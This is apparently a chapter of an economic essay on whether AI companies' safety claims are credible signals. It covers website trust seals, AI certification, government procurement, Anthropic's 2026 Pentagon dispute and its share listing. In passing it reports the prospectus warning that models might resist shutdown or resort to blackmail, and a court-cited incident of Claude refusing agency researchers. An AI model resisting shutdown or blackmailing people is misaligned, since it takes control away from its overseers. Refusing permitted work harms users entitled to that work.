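|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a shopper's trust only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. Here about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites held it, compared with 3.8 untrustworthy ones. Sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and might also be more likely to seek a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison among those sites alone and found that sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

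TRUSTe's checks were weak. It relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and some of its rules repeated what the law already required. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none had led a member to change anything. It had withdrawn two certificates in ten years. Certified sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, so it lost income whenever it refused a site.

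A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified up to $7,000 a year, but it required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, although the numbers are too small to rule out luck. Payment by the applicant therefore does not by itself make a certificate unreliable, at least when the certifier really checks. BBBOnLine's weakness was its small size. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

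Edelman argues that TRUSTe's seal stayed useful to bad sites because some shoppers are slow to learn to ignore it, or never do. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable, and later applicants could profit from the reputation those members had given it. Historical membership lists fit this account. SiteAdvisor rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006. These figures use the sites' later behaviour as a stand-in for their behaviour at the time.

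TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err on the harsh side, whereas an accreditation scheme would err towards trusting companies. It also said that two of the four bad examples on Edelman's blog had left the programme and that a database error had kept a third site on its list. Harshness doesn't explain why sealed sites did worse than unsealed ones under the same test. The point about privacy is better, because the seal concerned a site's privacy policy, while shoppers took it to mean that the site was safe. One certified site's policy allowed it to share addresses, and signing up there brought 485 emails a week.

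### How AI certificates compare

Buyers could misread ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, since "certified for responsible AI" sounds like a statement about the product. Here too, the supplier pays the certifier, and certifiers compete for clients. The certificate is also new, and its early holders include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Less careful companies can later use the reputation these names give it.

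The checking is much better than TRUSTe's was, however. An auditor visits, asks for records and returns every year, and accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. A company that keeps no records would find this hard to fake, but one with good records could easily pass while releasing dangerous models, because its decisions about releases are mostly outside what the auditor judges. ISO/IEC 42001 certification may therefore be better evidence that a company is organised than that it is cautious.

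Nobody appears to have run Edelman's test on AI certificates. It would require an outside measure of conduct for both certified and uncertified suppliers, such as serious incidents or the results of independent attacks on their products. The comparison may be impossible among the leading developers, because all of them may soon be certified.

Certificates can be useful even if they don't show which companies are best. Most companies that sell AI are not frontier developers, and many have never written down who can stop a release or what to do when a system fails. A shared minimum standard would be an improvement for them. It also reaches companies that would refuse a stricter test, as most websites refused BBBOnLine's.

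A certified company also has to keep records. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard lists impact assessments, records of where data came from, statements of intended use and limits, performance targets and monitoring logs. In the simple model, a certificate may be the cheap part of the work that makes exposure less likely, but the records behind it can later make exposure more likely. If the insurer's assistant mishandles letters from disabled customers, a court can ask the supplier for the assessment it wrote before release. A supplier that foresaw the problem and did nothing would be in more trouble than one that had never looked, so a careless company has a reason to keep its assessments vague.

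## Governments as buyers and the price of a safety stance

A government agency that buys an AI system asks for much of the same paperwork as the insurer, but it also writes its own purchasing rules and has powers over suppliers that an insurer lacks. It can reward a company's stance on safety with contracts, ignore it or, as Anthropic found in 2026, punish the company for it.

### What agencies ask to see

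*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) set the general rules for US agencies that buy AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending. As far as practicable, agencies must test a product before choosing it, and the contract must let them keep testing it, for example every quarter. Their own tests must use data that resembles the real work and that the supplier cannot see. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for others to reproduce.

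A hidden test is harder to fake than any document in the insurer's file. It raises p, the chance of exposure, for claims about how well a product does the agency's own work, but like the insurer's trial, it would miss most rare failures. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about housing or credit, agencies should also get enough information from suppliers to write an impact assessment. Under a companion memorandum, summarised by the National Law Review, an agency must stop using high-impact AI that misses the minimum requirements. But the agency can waive those requirements if it publishes its reasons, so it enforces the rules on itself.

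*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) added a different test in December 2025. The memorandum carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", which calls for language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide a usage policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased answers, and a summary document, which typically covers a model's training, risks and test scores. Agencies can also ask what the supplier's safety filters block, what its bias tests found and whether it changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. If the supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

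The large developers already publish most of the basic list, so a careless company can comply with little effort. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency may learn something about safety from a summary of risks, but it asks for the summary to judge neutrality.

European rules give outsiders more information about the AI that governments use. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, public bodies will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they first use it, and register that use in an EU database. The European Commission also publishes model contract clauses that give public buyers a right to audit the supplier, but buyers don't have to use them. In Britain, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly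 influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The department writes the record itself, partly from what the supplier tells it, so publishing it helps outsiders ask questions but doesn't confirm that it is accurate.

The two US memoranda exempt national security systems, such as those used to gather intelligence or command troops, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for defence. For those purchases, the military and its supplier mostly decide the safety terms between themselves.

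### The contract and the two refusals

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed history of Anthropic's work for the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

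Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk, and there is no sign that Anthropic lost any business over them in the first year or more.

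In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

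Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the limits. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

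Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In the same post, he accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling", treating its refusal as empty talk even though these measures made it expensive.

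Rivals accepted the Pentagon's wording. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and Axios reported that week that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban. It accepted all lawful purposes, but said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that its safety systems and security-cleared staff would stay involved. A few days later, after criticism, it tightened the wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". But he was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and OpenAI published only extracts of its contract, so outsiders can't tell which company asked for more protection in practice.

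### Two courts, two explanations

The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. Lin suspended one designation and the government-wide ban on 26 March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Their final rulings also went different ways:

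| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 military procurement law | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must mean harm | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Court struck down the designation and blocked the wider ban | Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

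Lin's order describes a weak case. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, and the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo, had also negotiated with Amodei. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government would probably have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

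The D.C. Circuit's majority saw no connection between the order and Anthropic's advocacy on safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing more to the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had found what appears to be the same incident harmless, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach",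 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, although Lin's injunction stops other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban.

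### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract is the smallest measure of the loss. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, about $140 million would have remained when Hegseth announced the designation. The true figure could be lower because the $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon had not promised to spend all of it.

Anthropic itself gave the largest estimate, telling the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. A company suing over its losses has reason to overstate them, and Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures within a month. By then, Anthropic had already suffered some harm. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one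 partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue lost in 2026 was probably well below the forecast, but Anthropic was still excluded from Pentagon contracts in November.

The clearest gain was among consumers. The day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 51% that day from the day before, and that removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295%. These one-day estimates don't show how many people stayed away from ChatGPT or paid for Claude. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, so some people already had the company in mind. Bringing in $100 million, a year's share of the contract, would take about 420,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Replacing $2 billion would take more than 8 million.

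The effect on recruitment is harder to measure. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief with the California court warning that the government's actions would chill professional debate, which shows sympathy among the people Anthropic wants to hire. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement. But Anthropic was already growing fast and retaining staff better than its rivals, so its later hiring figures can't show how much the refusal helped.

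Government lawyers argued that the company's rising valuation showed it had not suffered. Lin replied that her injunction had restored the earlier situation, so the rise could not show what the ban would have done. However, investors bought shares in November while the Pentagon still excluded the company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report, puts the listing's proceeds at $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised that way. The investors may have admired the refusal or thought the Pentagon's business too small to matter.

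### Whether a careless company would have refused

In the gazelle comparison, leaping is too risky for a slow animal. Here, any supplier that refused the clause risked the same contract and the same penalties, whether or not it cared how its model was used. Companies differ instead in what they gain by refusing. Let D be the loss from refusing, R the reward from audiences who admire the refusal, and v the value the company puts on keeping its model out of those uses. A company refuses if R + v is greater than D. Suppose D is 100, R is 70, and v is 50 for a careful company and 0 for a careless one. The careful company refuses and the careless one signs. If R is 130, both refuse, and the public cannot tell from the refusal which company is careful.

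The refusal is therefore informative only if Anthropic expected to gain less from public approval than it would lose from the penalties and losing the contract. It probably did, since Hegseth had told Amodei the consequences two days before Amodei refused, and nobody could have counted on the surge in downloads. But Hegseth had threatened both to ban the company as dangerous and to force it to cooperate because it was essential. Those threats are hard to believe together, so Amodei may have expected him to carry out neither.

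Anthropic also had more to lose by giving in than its rivals did, because it relied more on a reputation for caution. Even if both companies were purely selfish, Anthropic might have refused terms that xAI would sign. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept losses to keep a promise, whether from conviction, self-interest or both. It is weaker evidence of how carefully the company tests its models for other dangers, because the dispute was about neither testing nor catastrophic risk.

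Critics can fairly say that Anthropic refused little. It dropped most of its restrictions, and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because of what Claude could do reliably at the time, which leaves open using a better model for them later. He also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model and offered national security agencies free help with cyber defence.

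The Pentagon criticized Anthropic for refusing too much. In a memo, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own publicity and of demanding a say in military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable for any buyer, and the usual answer is to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic had ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

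Anthropic said it kept the two limits because giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company seeking a veto over the military would have had little reason to do. Anthropic's later work for the government fits this account, since the company had always said it wanted to serve the military within limits.

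### Reasons to say less about safety

If Lin is right about the Pentagon's motive, a company that wants similar limits should negotiate quietly, because the government punished the publicity. Silence would not have helped if the D.C. Circuit is right, and the lesson for suppliers is to accept the clause. Anthropic warned in its rehearing request that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The majority's reasoning also covers how a model is trained, not just what its maker says, so a model that refuses dangerous requests may be safer for the public and still be a supply chain risk to the Pentagon.

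Opponents can also use a company's warnings as evidence against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced models pose to the world. In the simple model, R is then negative for one audience, and a company that sells mainly to that audience does best to do its safety work quietly or under another name.

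In 2025 Britain and the US dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both kept testing models, so the new names don't prove that they did less.

The evidence is thinner for companies. In February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This changed Google's policy as well as its wording, and it reopened business that Google had given up with Project Maven. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 described its mission as ensuring that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity", while earlier filings had said "safely benefits humanity". The new version is close to wording OpenAI had used elsewhere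 for years, so the change may have had more to do with routine legal editing than with politics.

Other audiences gave companies reason to say more about safety, as the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 showed. Both companies' names also appeared on a White House accord about safety controls that month. Companies could still talk about safety despite a rule against "woke AI" and a ban on one supplier. The pressure to say less seems strongest where a company's limits would restrict what the government can do, and Anthropic was the only large developer to lose its Pentagon business over such limits.

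## Safety in fundraising and stock market listings

Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November 2026, nine months after the Pentagon dispute and two months after its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. They were buying a share of future profits, which safety can increase. A model that fails less often brings fewer lawsuits. Customers may stay longer with a supplier they trust, and regulators may be less strict with a company that has a good record. Warnings about AI can also help by implying that the technology is powerful.

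That last benefit requires no safety work. The others require some, but mainly the kind that protects the company. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. The disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, the measure saves shareholders $0.75 billion, less than it costs, and saves everyone else $5 billion. Insurers could return some of that $5 billion to the company by charging careful companies less. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

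Index funds own a slice of nearly every large company, so they would bear part of the wider damage and have reason to want more caution. But no investor can prepare for the worst case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time usually files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business to buyers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Its "risk factors", meaning things that could hurt the investment, fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway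 AI*. The rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The length of the section is a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum builds quantum computers, which few people expect to cause a global catastrophe.

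Anthropic gives its purpose on the cover as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" and quoted Anthropic's admission that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose.

Anthropic also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It says that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail, and that its own models might develop too fast for adequate safeguards. It usually explains how such events would hurt the business, for example through new regulation or a damaged reputation, because risk factors exist to tell investors how they could lose money. Nolan (2026),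 in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the Pentagon dispute and Dario Amodei's reputation are also listed.

Readers disagreed about how alarming the warnings were. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. thezvi, who has followed the company closely for years, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Both can be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than what Anthropic's own head of alignment science has said in public.

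#### Slowing down

Thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will use embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it must achieve this or lose to its rivals.

On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded firmer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and not to bend to "either business or political pressure". The two statements are compatible, because a company can hold back a model it doubts and still refuse to slow down alone when its models seem safe. But Amodei gave no test for "necessary", so nobody could easily show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

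The company's spending plans make waiting more expensive. By 10 November, it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. It owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computers. Pausing training would free some of them to serve customers, but the company would still have to pay its bills if customers left for a rival's newer model.

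The listing also made it easier for Anthropic to wait. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and received about $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together, these would cover next year's commitments three times over without any revenue. Amodei argued that a stronger financial position would strengthen the company's resolve. It at least makes a delay of some months affordable. Whether the company would choose to delay depends on who controls it.

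### Who can say no

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. It also divides votes and profits among five kinds of share:

| Share | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, staff and earlier investors | One each, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
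| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| Class F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

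Shareholders who want faster launches therefore can't force them. Anthropic warned buyers that its leaders might make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, according to *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. Shareholders who want more caution can't force it either. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of a listed benefit corporation's shares, about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price, sue over the balancing duty. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, and it gives the public no right to sue over that duty.

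The arrangement is only partly a costly signal. Benefit-corporation status alone requires little sacrifice. xAI had it too and dropped it in 2024 without announcing the change. Letting outsiders choose most of the board is a real sacrifice if they can use that power against the founders. thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Each founder also has more than 241 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $23 billion at the close of the first day's trading. Control of the company protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but they still have a personal interest in the share price.

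Investors had reason to worry about such a structure. Before the filing, the research company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and said the S-1 could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. It was waiting to learn whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its role. PitchBook evidently thought the details could do more harm than good. Both features survived and the shares still sold above the advertised price, so the structure was no obstacle to raising money, at least for a company whose quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

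#### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI's investors wanted changes to a company structure meant to put its mission first. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm that capped what investors could earn. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion, but it could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation that October and removed the caps. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

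The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and they obtained conditions before it went ahead. When OpenAI's directors decide matters of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. As written, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, although OpenAI's board largely decides what counts as a safety matter. The terms are weak evidence of what the company or its investors would have chosen, because officials negotiated them. SoftBank's condition is better evidence of what investors wanted, because it made up to $10 billion depend on the restructuring.

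### Why a prospectus differs from a press release

People who bought shares in an offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas shareholders who sue over a misleading press release generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable for a prospectus, which gives them a reason to check it.

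If Anthropic's shares fell to $50 after a falsehood came to light, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion across all 980 million shares, minus any part of the fall that the company could prove had other causes. In the simple model, this makes L far larger than it is for a blog post. Public enforcement against false claims about AI raises L further.

SEC staff also read drafts before the public does. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that they may ask a company to back up its claims or say more about its risks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed five confidential amendments before October and added new text on AI safety in its public amendment of 2 November. SEC staff may therefore have prompted some of the warnings. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company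 some weeks after a listing, so outsiders should be able to check whether it did.

When a company raises money from investors, false reassurance carries far more legal risk than excessive warning. A company that leaves out a danger can be sued if it materialises, whereas listing too many dangers only makes the document longer. Hanley and Hoberg (2012), in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*, analysed the wording of prospectuses and found that strong disclosure was an effective defence against lawsuits. A careless company would want that defence at least as much as a careful one.

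### Candour or advertising

Where Anthropic disclosed the dangers helps show whether it did so to attract investors. On its website for the share sale, the large quotation at the top is about faster science, economic growth and cures for diseases. The sales video has 11 chapters, of which one covers "Frontier and safety research" and three feature customers: a drug company, a consultancy and an insurer. The most frightening passages are in the section that lawyers write to prevent lawsuits. If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, it would have used more of it on the website and in the video.

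Safety is still part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that the founders' letter in the filing describes the company as "deeply values-driven", and that the company claims to take a "different approach from that of a typical company". Associated Press reporters concluded that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. After Reuters described a draft of the filing, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor in Anthropic, praised the company's "unique set of disclosures" on television. In the same interview he played the warnings down, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought the warnings themselves would sell shares.

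There is also evidence that the warnings are candid. Anthropic gave similar ones when it had nothing to sell to the public. After years of doing so, it could hardly leave them out of a prospectus, because the omission could itself mislead buyers. The warnings also carry legal risk outside securities law. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A prospectus that protects a company against claims from its shareholders may help other plaintiffs prove that it knew of the danger.

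Campbell and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that riskier companies disclose more risk, and that share prices reflect this information. Readers can therefore learn from risk factors what dangers a company faces, but not how carefully it handles them. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

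The most likely explanation for the 93 pages is that Anthropic was being legally cautious and also believed much of what it wrote. The self-promotional part is its claim to be unusually fit to manage the danger, which a buyer would find hardest to check. The company had little chance to defend that claim during the sale, and it declined to answer the Los Angeles Times column, citing rules that restrict what a company can say while it is listing.

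### Money for a company with no product

Safe Superintelligence is a purer case, because it had only its people and its promise to sell. In September 2024, three months after Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders announced it, the company had about ten employees and raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025, still without a product or revenue, it had raised another $2 billion at a reported $32 billion, more than six times the earlier valuation.

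The promise of safety probably did not bring in all of this money. Sutskever is one of the most celebrated AI researchers, and investors were also backing other well-known people who had left OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025. It had not released a product either, and safety was not its main pitch. Investors valued Sutskever's company at more than twice as much, but one comparison isn't enough to tell whether they were paying for his record, his promise of safety or his chance of success.

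The name Safe Superintelligence also contains two claims, one about care and one about power. The company plans to sell nothing before it builds superintelligence, so its investors make money only if the claim about power comes true. Raising money this way gives the company some independence from customers, but investors who have paid for superintelligence will eventually want the company to deliver it.

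### Whether safety talk builds a moat

An analyst at PitchBook has argued that talking about safety builds a moat, an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Rivals can easily copy talk, so the claim is stronger if it means a reputation that took years to earn. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that this kind of reputation helped it recruit researchers, and such a reputation may also keep cautious customers loyal. Laws that only established companies can afford to follow would protect those companies more, but they depend on lawmakers.

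The evidence favours explanations other than safety for Anthropic's commercial lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's position mainly to its early focus on business customers. Caution also counted against Anthropic with at least one financial observer, Hobart (2026), who writes in *Understanding Anthropic* that he was slow to take the company seriously as a business because it was a breakaway from OpenAI that seemed more cautious and less commercial.

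Share prices would be a better test of the moat claim than opinions, and studies of other industries give it little support. Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, measured how the share prices of American companies moved after good and bad news about their treatment of staff, communities and the environment. Prices fell clearly after bad news and slightly, on average, after good news, although they rose when a company with a poor record made amends. If AI is similar, investors punish a safety scandal much more than they reward safety work, so share prices add more to L than to R.

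Nobody could run such a test on Anthropic's own shares before 19 November 2026, when they began trading. The company had priced them at $83, above its advertised range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed just over $97, up 17% from the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, or about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued.

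A 17% rise is weak evidence of how investors value safety. Over several decades, American listings have gained an average of nearly a fifth on their first day, and buyers in November were paying for growth, governance and safety reputation together. The share price will be more informative when Anthropic next delays or restricts a model. A fall would still have at least two possible causes, because a delay means lost sales and may also reveal that the model was more dangerous than investors had assumed.

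## Voluntary safety measures as a way to head off binding law

Binding rules could hurt an AI company more than a fall in its share price, because a regulator might stop it from releasing a model. A company can sometimes avoid such rules by voluntarily doing part of what they would require, so that lawmakers see less need to act. This is usually called forestalling regulation.

### Doing just enough

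Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled forestalling a law as a game. Companies first decide how much to do voluntarily. People who want a law then decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. The two sides fight over how strict the law should be only if these people organise. Companies can therefore prevent the fight by doing just enough at the start that organising isn't worthwhile.

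Suppose a law would give the public protection worth 80, and a campaign certain to succeed would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 50 after subtracting the cost. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 50, a campaign would add less than it costs, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid more than a third of what the law would have required, and the public is no worse off than if it had campaigned. If a campaign had only an even chance of success, the companies would need to provide just over 20 to prevent it.

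So forestalling a law isn't always bad for the public, but in this example the public can see how much protection it has. If companies provide protection worth 10 and the public believes it is worth more than 50, nobody campaigns for a law and the public is left with 10. Outsiders can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, so companies may only need the public to believe it is protected. The value of avoiding the law is then part of R in the simple model, and a company can gain it by making an empty claim.

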